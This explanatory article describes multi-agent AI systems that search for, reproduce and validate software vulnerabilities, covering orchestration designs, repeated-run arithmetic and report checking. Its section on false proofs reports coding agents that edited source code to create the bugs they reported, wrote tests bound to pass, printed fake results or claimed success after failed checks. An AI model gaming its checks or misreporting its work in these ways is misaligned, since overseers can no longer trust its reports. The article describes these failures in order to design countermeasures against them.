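# AI agents that direct other coding agents to find and reproduce software vulnerabilities

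## Software vulnerabilities, exploits and coding agents

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program should prevent. Security researchers have long searched for such flaws by hand and with automatic tools. Since 2024, and much more since early 2026, companies, academics and attackers have also used coding agents. These are language models that can read, write and run code in a loop until they finish a task. In the larger systems, another agent or an ordinary program directs many coding agents at once.

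### From discovery to installed fix

CERT/CC, a security team at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a vulnerability in its handbook on reporting flaws, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. This covers an online shop whose order form accepts negative quantities. A customer who orders one kettle at £30 and minus one toaster at £25 gets a bill for £5. The program does what its code tells it to do, but the shop never meant to sell kettles for £5. A misspelt product name is also a mistake in the software, but it isn't a vulnerability because it doesn't let anyone do something they shouldn't be able to do.

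CERT/CC divides the handling of a vulnerability into six phases. A finder discovers the flaw and reports it to the vendor (whoever makes or maintains the software). The vendor checks the report and ranks it among other pending reports, then prepares and tests a fix, usually a code patch. The vulnerability is then disclosed publicly. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the fix, and their copies stay vulnerable until they do.

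*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is a guide that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with the National Security Agency and with Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. It advises vendors to acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two or three business days, and to say what a good report contains. An ideal report includes a proof of concept, a small test that shows the vulnerability is real, often by causing a crash, and does nothing further. For the shop, a two-line order with a £5 total would be enough. The guide cautions against long embargoes, the periods in which finder and vendor keep the flaw secret, because an attacker may find it independently before they end.

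Most disclosures also produce a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry has its own identifier, so vendors and users can be sure they mean the same flaw. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program, many of them the software's own makers, assign the identifiers. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), they do so whether or not a fix is available, so a CVE entry does not mean that a patch exists.

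The same rules affect how to interpret CVE counts, a common measure of what AI systems have found. If a hundred products share one piece of faulty code, they share one CVE. Flaws in software that was never publicly available should not get a CVE, so those that a company finds in its private systems mostly stay out of the catalogue. A CVE count is therefore a poor measure of how many products a set of flaws affects, and it can be much lower than the number of flaws found.

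### Zero-days, n-days and the patch as a guide

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. An attacker who has one can exploit it before a patch exists and usually before the people at risk have been warned.

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026), an annual review for Google's threat intelligence group, uses a narrower definition of "zero-day" that includes only vulnerabilities attackers exploited before a patch was public. It counted 90 in 2025, 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. It excludes flaws that researchers find and vendors fix before anyone attacks, even though these were zero-days in the wider sense until they were reported. A company's claim that its agents found hundreds of zero-days in a year can therefore be consistent with Google's count of fewer than a hundred.

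An n-day is a disclosed vulnerability, usually one with a fix that many systems have not yet installed. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, attributes a large share of real-world harm to n-days and considers them in some ways the more dangerous kind of vulnerability. Because a patch changes the faulty code, attackers can compare the old and new versions, work out what was wrong, and target systems that have not installed the patch. Security specialists call the time between a patch's release and its installation the patch gap.

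Vendors can hardly stop attackers from working backwards from a patch by keeping quiet about the flaw it fixes. CISA and its partners advise against silent fixes, where a vendor repairs a flaw without mentioning it, because customers who don't know that an update matters for security are slower to install it. Anthropic describes working backwards from a patch as slow, specialised labour in the past, which gave defenders time and protected customers who were slow to update. That time was getting shorter even before agents took up much of the work. Charrier and colleagues report a shrinking interval between the disclosure of n-days and their widespread exploitation by espionage groups linked to China.

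### Finding, reproducing and exploiting

News reports often say an AI system "hacked" a program when it did one of three different things. Finding a vulnerability means locating a flaw that nobody had pointed out. Reproducing one means triggering a known vulnerability in a controlled copy of the affected software. Building an exploit means producing a program or input that uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine.

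In the shop example, a reviewer reads the order code and finds that no line rejects negative numbers. This is only a suspicion, because another part of the program might refuse the order before payment. A colleague reproduces the flaw by installing a private copy of the shop, placing the order and seeing a total of £5. To exploit it, a thief would need the kettle to be delivered, and a warehouse clerk could prevent that by noticing the negative quantity and refusing to pack the order.

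Language models often report vulnerabilities that cannot then be reproduced. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes how the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare used AI to search more than fifty of its own code repositories, warns that a model told to look for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. Reports hedged with words like "possibly" and "potentially" far outnumber solid ones. Running a test resolves many of the hedged reports, so a finding with a proof of concept is much more useful to the person who has to deal with it.

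A model asked to reproduce a known vulnerability may instead crash the program through an unrelated flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an AI research group, describes a benchmark called CyberGym that contains 1,507 historical vulnerabilities. The model gets a description of each and must produce an input that crashes the program. To exclude crashes from unrelated flaws, the benchmark counts a crash only if the patched version of the program does not crash on the same input.

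Turning a crash into an exploit can be much harder than causing the crash, as memory errors show. A program written in C or C++ may reserve space for a fifty-letter name but fail to check that the name fits. A longer name then overwrites adjacent data, an error known as a buffer overflow. Almost any overflow can crash the program. To take control of the program, an attacker has to determine exactly what is written where, despite defences in operating systems and browsers designed to prevent this. Memory errors made up roughly 35% of the exploited zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted for 2025.

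Some real vulnerabilities don't allow such a takeover. ExploitGym, another benchmark in Epoch AI's review, gives models 898 real vulnerabilities and asks them to run code of their own choosing on the target, which they prove by retrieving a secret string. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow this, even with the standard defences switched off. For the rest, even a perfect reproduction of the flaw would not let a model run its own code. A related benchmark, ExploitBench, awards partial credit on a scale of 16 capabilities, from lesser ones such as reading arbitrary parts of memory up to full control.

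A flaw may sit in code that no outsider's input reaches. Cloudflare treats whether code is faulty and whether outside input can reach it as separate questions, and found that models answer each better when asked one at a time. The company also says that a real attack rarely uses a single bug. It combines several, each minor on its own, so building an exploit requires a skill that finding and reproducing bugs do not.

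Success at building exploits also doesn't show that a model can find vulnerabilities. ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the model a description of the flaw, so a high score doesn't show whether it could have found that flaw in a large codebase. For this reason, Epoch AI assessed the two abilities separately in Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026 only to selected organisations. It found a clear advance in building exploits but an uncertain one in finding vulnerabilities, because the surge in discoveries after the model's release coincided with a surge in spending on the search. Attackers can often skip the search by exploiting an n-day, a vulnerability that someone else has already found and whose patch shows where to look.

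Terms are used loosely in this field. Epoch AI's account of exploit development includes inputs that only crash a program, while Cloudflare also uses "proof of concept" for a working chain of several bugs. What a system was given and what it had to produce are a better guide to what it achieved than the term used for the result.

### Fuzzing and earlier automation

Automatic search for vulnerabilities is much older than language models. The most widely used method, fuzzing, feeds a program masses of random input and records what makes it fail. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016), which introduced a large fuzzing service for open-source software, recommends combining fuzzing with "sanitizers", built-in checks that catch errors such as buffer overflows. Fuzzing doesn't require any understanding of what a program is for, but this also limits what it can find. If a shop's software wrongly charges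 £5 for a kettle without failing, an ordinary fuzzer won't detect the error.

In the same year, the US defence research agency DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which seven fully automatic systems spent eleven hours finding flaws in unfamiliar programs, proving the flaws were real and patching their own copies. The system with the highest attack score combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, a mathematical technique for working out which inputs lead to which parts of a program. The organisers had made the task easier by giving the programs only a few basic operations for interacting with the outside world, whereas coding agents work on ordinary, unmodified software.

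### Coding agents, harnesses and orchestrators

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. In a coding agent, some of the text it produces requests an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next request. The loop ends when the model marks the task as done or the budget runs out.

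Vulnerability research suits this loop well. Cloudflare describes how Mythos Preview writes code to trigger a suspected bug, compiles it in an isolated workspace and runs it. If the program misbehaves as predicted, the suspicion holds. If not, the model uses the error output to revise its guess and tries again.

Everything in the loop has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Each token, a word or piece of a word, can bear on every other, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of pairwise relationships. Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as the window fills, well before it is full. When space runs short, the usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The summary may omit a detail that seemed trivial but turns out to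 matter for finding a subtle flaw.

When Cloudflare first pointed a general coding agent at whole repositories, each session covered too little of the code. Cloudflare estimates that one session on a hundred-thousand-line repository usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the surface before the agent's context is compacted. This is an engineering team's rule of thumb, not a measurement, but if it is right, a single pass would take about a thousand sessions, even with no overlap between them. A person or a program therefore has to assign parts of the code to sessions and track which parts have been covered.

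The harness is all the software around the models: tools, stored records, checks and, in larger systems, an orchestrator. The orchestrator decides which coding agent does what, and when. It can be a language model agent or an ordinary program that works through a queue. Each agent under it starts with an empty context window and a narrow task. In the arrangement Anthropic describes, such an agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand, which keeps its failed attempts out of the lead agent's context window.

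Much of the apparent benefit of orchestration may come from repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, this equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that finds a certain flaw one time in ten would find it at least once in ten runs about 65% of the time, without any coordination. Real runs do somewhat worse than the formula if they share a model that tends to miss the same things each time, and someone still has to separate the true finding from the false ones.

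The same guide points out that any test of an agent measures the model and the harness together. For systems that hunt vulnerabilities, this raises the question of what directing many coding agents adds to using one, given the same model and budget. The answer also matters for models already available to the public, because a developer tests a model in particular harnesses before release, and other people keep building new ones afterwards. If orchestration adds a lot, a released model may come to find and exploit flaws that it missed in those tests, without any change to the model itself.

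## How one agent divides a search among many

A coding agent pursues one hypothesis at a time. That suits ordinary programming, where the job is to build one feature or fix one bug, but a search for vulnerabilities consists of thousands of small, mostly unrelated questions. Cloudflare describes human researchers as picking one feature and one kind of flaw, examining that thoroughly, and then starting again somewhere else, several thousand times for a large codebase. An agent that attempts the whole search in one session soon fills its context window, so Cloudflare estimates that a session usefully covers about 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository.

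Longer sessions don't solve the problem. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), a fuller account of the same project, reports that in early runs the context window filled after about an hour, and the agent then lost track of bugs it had already found. A single connection error could wipe out hours of work. Cloudflare moved to many short sessions, each with a narrow task. This requires a coordinator to choose the tasks, keep the results and detect when two agents have found the same flaw. Agents are literally directing other agents only if that coordinator is a language model.

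### From DARPA's contests to teams of agents

Systems that hunt for vulnerabilities divided up the work before they used language models. In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, each finalist's system had to divide its servers among its tasks. Both the scheduler and the workers were conventional programs.

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and added language models. Its targets were real open-source projects important to healthcare, energy and other infrastructure, according to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025). In the final, seven systems ran for around 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

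DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang, Park and colleagues counted 25 in *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest's code and logs.

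Five of the seven systems ran fuzzers and language model agents side by side. The agents read the code and wrote inputs to trigger flaws. In most cases, they first listed suspicious places in the code and discarded the weak candidates. Three teams split this work further, with one agent working out how to make the program reach the suspect code and another how to make that code fail. Inputs that came close to triggering a flaw went to the fuzzers, which could vary them until something crashed.

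Zhang and colleagues reran plain fuzzing alone and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Six of the systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, an advantage that Zhang and colleagues attribute largely to the language models.

The teams disagreed about how much to leave to those models. Second-place Trail of Bits wrote fixed workflows and used a model only where older tools fell short. Third-place Theori gave its agents as much freedom as it could. Team Atlanta, the winner, ran many independent methods at once and kept any that found something the others didn't. Its score was nearly 80% higher than the runner-up's, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to whose systems stayed running, so the ranking is weak evidence for variety or any other way of dividing the work.

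*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in 2024, describes an earlier, smaller academic project in which language models directed other language models. The system ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A planner explores a website and decides which pages to examine. A manager chooses among six specialists, most of which focus on a single kind of web flaw, and reads their reports before deciding which to send next. In one run, several specialists found nothing, but the manager used their reports to send a different specialist to the site's administration page, where it succeeded.

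Single agents have trouble abandoning one kind of attack and trying another. The team design addresses this by leaving the backtracking to the manager, so a specialist never has to change its approach.

Zhu and colleagues tested the team on private copies of software with 14 known web flaws, all published after GPT-4's training data ended. The title calls these flaws zero-days in the sense that the agents got no description of them. The team succeeded on 18% of single attempts and exploited 42% of the flaws at least once in five attempts. A run cost $4.39 on average, or about $24 per success. The team did 4.3 times as well as a lone GPT-4 agent on single attempts but only twice as well when both had five, so a lone agent could match some of the team's advantage by trying again.

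Removing the planner and manager and picking specialists at random cut the single-attempt success rate to about a thirteenth. Replacing the specialists with one general agent roughly halved it. Direction seems to have mattered more than specialisation, but the numbers are tiny. With 14 flaws and five attempts at each, the larger drop was from about thirteen successes to about one. The researchers also helped the agents by collecting reading material for each specialist by hand. A planner can only divide up what it has seen, and the agents never exploited a flaw in the ticketing program alf.io that lay behind an address the site didn't mention anywhere.

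### Who decides what each agent does

Anthropic's system for Claude Mythos Preview is much simpler than that team. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model first rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting flaws. A file that only defines some constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. Agents then work down the list from the highest-rated files. Each agent concentrates on one file in its own isolated copy of the project, reading the code and running the program to test its suspicions. It then submits either a report with a proof of concept or a statement that it found nothing. A final agent checks whether each report is real and important enough to pursue.

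Each agent gets a different file so that the search turns up a variety of bugs. Otherwise, hundreds of copies of the same model would tend to find the same one. Carlini and colleagues describe no agent that hands out work to the others. A model ranks the files, and the work is then assigned solely by that ranking.

Cloudflare's harness has more stages. An agent first reads the repository with the help of subagents, writes a document on how the software fits together and where outside data enters, and draws up the initial tasks. Each task pairs one kind of flaw with one part of the code. The harness comes with about ten kinds of flaw, and the agent can define others specific to the codebase. Hunter agents, typically about fifty at once, then work through the tasks, and each may start a few helpers. A separate validator tries to disprove whatever they report.

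The results lead to further tasks. The harness queues another pass over any area that a hunter touched but didn't cover properly. If a confirmed flaw is in a library that several projects share, tracing agents check each project in turn to see whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw, and hunters then search the projects where it can. Most systems look at one repository at a time, so they would miss a flaw in one repository that is exposed through another.

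Ordinary code runs Cloudflare's queue. Every stage writes to a shared database, and each agent gets only the material for its own job, so it uses less than a quarter of its context window. Cloudflare considered letting one agent manage subagents instead, but it needed hundreds of investigations that could outlast any single run and that later agents could compare. Agents still have some influence over the queue, because a hunter that finds something promising outside its task can start a sibling to investigate while it continues its own work. Siblings accounted for about 9% of all tasks, though the share ranged from almost nothing to about a fifth depending on the model.

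IronCurtain, an open-source system by the security researcher Niels Provos, comes closest to an agent directing other agents. According to its project page, an orchestrator reads a journal of the investigation so far, chooses the next specialist agent and writes that specialist's assignment. The orchestrator never reads the target program's source code. One specialist maps the code and records facts without drawing conclusions. Others design, build and check small test programs, use them to try out hypotheses, or reproduce findings independently. Each specialist starts with an empty context window, reads what it needs from files on disk, and returns control to the orchestrator. An investigation might take a dozen rounds. A person steps in if work on a test program stalls, and again when the orchestrator considers the investigation finished.

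Provos has described the orchestrator in two ways that seem to conflict. An earlier post, reprinted by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, calls it an agent and a "strategic router". *The day after the zero-days* (Provos, August 2026) instead describes "an orchestrator that is not itself an LLM" (large language model). The orchestrator probably has two layers. A model chooses the next step, and a fixed program determines which steps exist, limits how often a loop can repeat and calls for a person when the work stalls. The fixed program matters because a model working alone can end an investigation early by reporting that the code looks fine.

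Each arrangement has drawbacks. Anthropic's ranked list is easy to run on a large scale, but it doesn't let a discovery in one file change what happens in the next. IronCurtain's orchestrator can follow a lead wherever it goes, one step after another, but it depends heavily on the journal. In the first test, the journal-keeping wasn't good enough to keep the system on track, and Provos had to steer the work by hand. An investigation costs about $30 or $150, depending on the Claude model used, according to the estimate in the post that APNIC reprinted. Cloudflare's database allows both a broad search and follow-up on discoveries, but it requires a far more complex system.

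Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a harness that divides the work further, coordinating more than a hundred specialised agents across several models. Researchers used it to find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows networking and authentication components. It is unclear from this result how many of the agents were necessary.

*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, compares a team with single agents more directly, giving its team and several rival systems the same underlying model. The team's analysis agent proposes flaws and a critic challenges them. A planner then lists the steps for triggering the flaw, other agents carry out each step and interpret the result, and the planner revises the list. An orchestrator controls which agents have which tools and when to stop. With Gemini 3 Pro, the team solved 37.3% of the CyberGym reproduction tasks, against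 21.5% for the best single agent. In a separate test of finding flaws without a description, it scored 20% against 5%. Scores in that test are multiples of 2.5%, which implies about forty tasks, so the difference is probably eight flaws against two.

Part of that gain comes from the team's long-term memory rather than from dividing the work. The researchers stocked this memory with expert knowledge in advance, and it grows from task to task. With an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full team scored 31.5% on CyberGym, the team without its memory 22.6%, and the best single agent 16.9%. Removing the memory therefore erased about three-fifths of the team's lead over the single agent. Removing the ability to run code had a larger effect, cutting the full team's score to 14.3%, below the single agent's. VulTrail, a rival system in which several agents debate suspected flaws without running anything,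 scored 5.6% with Gemini 3 Pro, also below the single agent, which could run tests. In a later conference presentation, He and colleagues report a CyberGym score of 74.2% for the team with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The arithmetic of repeated search

Much of what these systems do is search again. The pass@*k* formula applies here too: if one run finds a particular flaw with probability *p*, then *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and at least one of them finds it with probability

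1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each run has an independent 50% chance of finding a flaw, two runs find it 75% of the time and three runs 87.5%. A chance near 50% is plausible, since Cloudflare's records suggest that a single run of its early system found only about half of the bugs that several runs found between them, and mostly the simpler ones. Flaws that are harder to find need many more runs. If each run has a 1% chance, it takes about 300 runs to reach a 95% chance of success.

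In Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Carlini and colleagues ran their system about a thousand times for under $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the cost of finding the flaw includes the other runs. The same search also produced several dozen other findings, which works out at a few hundred dollars each. A search of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. These sums cover the agents' work. Anthropic also hires security professionals to check reports before it sends them to maintainers.

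The thousand OpenBSD runs were closer to a survey of the whole system than to a thousand attempts at one problem, because the agents were looking at different files. A run that started in the right file presumably had a much better than one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, and most of the others had almost none. It would therefore be a mistake to give every run a one-in-a-thousand chance, which would imply that a second thousand runs would find the flaw only about 63% of the time.

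Repeated runs usually find fewer flaws than the formula predicts because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the flaws in a codebase are easy, with a 90% chance of discovery in each run, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. One run finds half of all the flaws on average, the same as if every flaw had *p* = 0.5. Three runs find nearly all of the easy flaws but only 27% of the hard ones, or about 64% overall, compared with the 87.5% that the formula predicts for *p* = 0.5. The more the flaws differ in difficulty, the less repetition adds. If a model always finds one half and never the other, runs after the first find nothing new.

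Identical runs share the model's blind spots, and they may share others. If all the agents searching for vulnerabilities rely on one document about the software, and that document omits an entry point, they may all overlook it.

The GPT-4 team fell short of the formula in this way. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance of success, five attempts should have exploited 63% of the flaws, but the team exploited 42%. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of agents that reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel, found a sharper limit. One run reproduced 56 of 100 flaws, and an identical second run reproduced 52. Independent runs would together have reproduced about 79, but these reproduced 63 because they mostly succeeded on the same flaws. A third attempt at the remaining flaws added one more, and further attempts added none.

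Failures also seem to be more stable than successes. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in the business logic of programs, repeated ten successful attempts and ten failed ones under the same conditions. Five of the successful attempts failed when repeated, and all ten failed attempts failed again. Twenty selected cases are suggestive at best, but the results fit a model that finds some flaws only some of the time and consistently misses others.

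In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a study by a company that sells code-scanning tools, repeating a scan produced few additional known flaws but many additional reports to check. Models scanned the same JavaScript code five times. Of the known flaws they found at all, 85% turned up in all five scans. Only 14% of their other reports did, and about half appeared just once. Some of these other reports may be real flaws missing from the reference list, which came from the company's own scanner.

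Judging candidates in batches can also make reruns less useful. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), an agent scanned Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with the same settings. It judged suspicious pieces of code in batches, and when its verdict on one changed between runs, its verdicts on others in the same batch tended to change too. Verdicts in different batches were unrelated, so a batch of twenty candidates behaved partly like one decision. Three runs recovered about 76% of everything the ten runs found, and five recovered about 86%, but these percentages don't measure how much of the real total the search reached.

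The obvious remedy is to make the runs differ. Anthropic assigns them different files, and Cloudflare assigns them different kinds of flaw. Another way is to change the model. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), researchers ran 24 configurations twice each on the same code. Depending on the configuration, an average run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws that the two runs found together. All 24 configurations together found 265 confirmed flaws, while the best configuration found 160. Using a different model thus exposed many flaws that a second run of the best configuration would have missed. Cloudflare also reports that each model finds a different share of the bugs, and it designed its harness so that engineers can swap models freely.

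### What goes wrong at scale

Running hundreds of agents introduces failures that a single agent doesn't have, and many of them look like successful runs. For example, an AI provider's server sometimes sends an error message as if it were a normal reply. Cloudflare's orchestrator treated such a reply as a sign that a hunter had finished its task and found nothing, so it could record an unexamined area as clean. The harness now checks the text of replies for these errors. It also treats a report of no findings as shallow work and sends the task back to the queue.

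Cloudflare advises making records durable before adding more agents. Its harness saves findings as they arrive, so a crash loses only the task in progress. Some runs take many hours, and the longest took a little over 14.

The AI Cyber Challenge shows how much a weak coordinator can hurt a system's results. The main scheduling machine of the team Lacrosse ran out of memory, and the system stopped working. The team's results consisted almost entirely of more than 1,200 proofs of the same planted flaw. Two stronger teams stopped scoring partway through. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was Wireshark, a network analysis program whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. They estimate that a system that reliably applied only standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

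Every large search produces duplicate reports, and Lacrosse's 1,200 proofs are an extreme case. Agents working separately report the same flaw in different words, or report several symptoms of one mistake as separate mistakes. Comparing every report with every other soon becomes impractical, because ten thousand reports make about fifty million pairs. Cloudflare uses ordinary code to pick out reports that mention the same files, functions or unusual terms, and then asks an agent whether one fix would resolve them all. Even so, about two-fifths of the reports that reached its shared pool were duplicates.

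Grouping crashes too broadly loses real flaws. Five of the contest's planted flaws were in one function of a program and differed only by line number, so several systems that grouped crashes by function treated them as one. Endless loops in a Java program caused a similar problem, because a program that hangs leaves much the same trace whatever the cause.

Agents tend to return to kinds of flaw they have already found, and this drift is hard to notice because a search can keep producing findings while it neglects everything else. To counter this, Cloudflare uses a grid of codebase areas and kinds of flaw. The harness creates new hunting tasks for squares that seem to have little coverage, and repeats this until the extra passes stop producing findings. Each extra pass costs about half as much as the first hunt.

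A full grid shows where agents have looked, but not whether they would have recognised a flaw there. Cloudflare declines to estimate how many bugs its system misses because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real codebase. Its engineers instead track whether reruns find new bugs, and reruns still find them.

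## How reported vulnerabilities are checked

Agents that find real bugs also report bugs that don't exist. Both kinds of report are equally fluent, so someone has to check the code to tell them apart. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a paper on filtering such reports, says that the project behind the data-transfer program curl closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, after AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs, paused its Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026 because it could not sort through the volume of submissions.

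Cloudflare tunes its hunter agents to over-report, because a bug that looks trivial may become serious when combined with others. This makes sense only if later stages check the reports and remove the false ones before an engineer has to read them.

### From a claim to a confirmed flaw

The checks that take the least work come first. Before a hunter can file a report, it must state who the attacker is and what boundary the flaw lets that attacker cross. Cloudflare introduced this rule to stop empty reports, such as a warning that a user with permission to write to a database can write to it. In the online shop example, the rule would stop a report that the owner can change the prices.

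Ordinary code then checks that the files and paths named in the report exist, and that the proposed patch and test are at least well-formed. These checks take almost no compute, and their results don't depend on how persuasive the report is.

Next, a separate agent rereads the code and tries to disprove the claim. This validator has different instructions and can't file findings of its own. Cloudflare separates finding from checking because an agent that checks its own findings approves everything. In Cloudflare's experience, setting two agents against each other removes much more noise than telling one agent to be careful, though the company gives no figures.

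A validator that only reads can still be misled. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026), a paper on finding recurring flaws in AI software, warns that a report can bias the model judging it. The model may accept a report that cites a code location that doesn't exist or a condition that never arises.

Cloudflare requires a test that demonstrates the flaw in the unmodified code. Its stated rule is to treat a finding without a working test as fake, although it also keeps a category for plausible findings that a person needs to reproduce. If an agent only lacks a tool, such as a virtual machine running a particular operating system, it can file a request, and the harness reruns the task once a person supplies the tool. Agents had filed 25,472 such requests across 128 repositories by June 2026.

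The remaining findings go to a second system, which runs on a different model and first merges duplicates. An agent then determines whether an outsider could reach each flaw in the software as Cloudflare runs it. The agent consults configuration files, internal documentation and tickets, and checks whether the flaw is still in the latest version of the code. Some findings are exploitable now, while others are real but unreachable by an attacker, or belong to a different component.

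This last check mostly affects how urgent a bug is. In Cloudflare's example of a typical repository of about 30,000 lines, one pass turns 100 raw candidates into 80 distinct bugs, of which only about ten are serious enough for the company to rush out a fix.

### Proofs that prove nothing

Some of Cloudflare's agents edited the source code so that their exploit would work, then reported the bug they had created. Others wrote tests that were bound to pass, such as one showing that a function for executing commands executes commands. Other exploits ran properly but relied on a scenario that made no sense, such as an attacker who already had the access the exploit was supposed to provide.

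*PoC-Gym* (2026), a study of how models write proofs for known flaws, found further kinds of false proof. Some programs only printed the expected result. Others contained a small imitation of the faulty code and attacked that instead. One reported success after its own check had failed. In the shop example, the first kind would be a script that prints "total: £5" without placing an order, and the second would be a script that builds a toy shop with the same mistake and places the order there.

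False proofs of vulnerabilities are common enough to justify checking for them. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes FALCON, which looks for security flaws in newly changed code by running small test attacks against it. FALCON records each run to confirm that the attack called the targeted code and that the evidence came from that code. These checks rejected 11.39% of the attacks because their evidence was misleading. Some of those attacks could otherwise have led FALCON to report flaws in secure code.

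Ordinary code can detect some of this cheating. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes a system that checks firmware and chip designs on which a device's security depends. The system compares the project before and after the agent's work, and marks a proof as unverified if the agent changed anything besides test code and build files, or never ran a test. This comparison can only downgrade an agent's claim. A separate reviewer agent judges whether the test demonstrates the bug, and it sees the actual changes and the output of the last command as well as the first agent's explanation.

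Another remedy is to run the test again. In *AnyPoC* (2026), a checker agent decides what observable sign the bug should produce, such as a particular error. It then copies the test into a fresh workspace, runs it and relies only on its own result. This exposes tests whose reported output the first agent invented. A test that triggers the bug may still depend on settings that nobody would use in practice, so a person reviews the final report.

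Before Cloudflare's system proposes a fix, it checks that the test fails without the patch and passes with it. This rules out tests that give the same result whatever the code does. But a test can meet this requirement even if the old behaviour wasn't a flaw, because a patch that removed a legitimate feature could also change the result.

### When the proof fails

A working proof is strong evidence that a flaw is real, but a failed attempt to produce one is much weaker evidence that it isn't. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a team of agents that tries to confirm reported flaws in web software. The team receives the suspected type of flaw, its location in the source code, the code itself and a running copy of the program. One agent plans, a second answers the planner's questions about the code, and a third carries out the attempts. Fixed tests outside the team check for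 effects such as unauthorised access to a database.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 40 known critical flaws. With up to five attempts at each, a team of agents confirmed 12, or 30%. A single agent with the same information and budget confirmed seven. When the researchers withheld the source code and the details of the report, the team confirmed only four. The withheld information therefore helped more than dividing the work did, though the numbers are small.

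All 40 flaws were real, but 28 went unproved, and a rule that treats every unproved report as fake would have discarded them. Three of the 28 were poorly suited to the experiment, for example because the source code wasn't available. The researchers examined the other 25 and traced 19 of the failures to the planner, which often misunderstood what the flaw allowed an attacker to do. In two cases it declared a flaw unexploitable without exploring it properly.

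A current model would probably confirm many more of the 40, but any model will fail to confirm some real flaws. Sajadi and colleagues therefore leave unconfirmed reports for a person to review. In *Mjolnir*, an agent closes a finding after a failed proof only if the attempt uncovered a safeguard in the code that prevents exploitation. Cloudflare's stricter rule saves its engineers' time but discards an unknown number of real flaws.

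### Memory errors and logic errors

Memory errors are unusually easy to confirm because a tool can detect when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues use one called AddressSanitizer, which they consider a perfect way to separate real memory bugs from invented ones. Anthropic used an earlier Claude model to search the Firefox browser for bugs and reported 112, all of which proved to be real.

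Cloudflare, however, saw more false positives in languages such as C and C++, where memory errors are possible, than in languages that prevent them. The two experiences are compatible because C code gives a model many more places to suspect a memory error, and AddressSanitizer can confirm only the suspicions that an agent turns into a test.

A logic error, such as the one in the shop's order form, produces no such clear sign. A test can show that the total is £5 but not that the shop meant to charge more, so whoever checks the report has to know what the software is supposed to do.

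Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview is good at finding logic errors. For example, it can identify the flaw when a login function that should admit only authorised users also admits others. They acknowledge, however, that the memory checker, their nearly perfect means of confirming memory errors, cannot confirm logic errors. A system that accepted only what a memory checker confirms would avoid most false reports, but it would miss some very serious flaws, such as several logic errors Mythos Preview found that let anyone become an administrator without logging in.

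A confirmed memory error may still be of little use to an attacker. Mythos Preview found one in FFmpeg that 16 years of fuzzing and human review had missed, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

### What Cloudflare's figures measure

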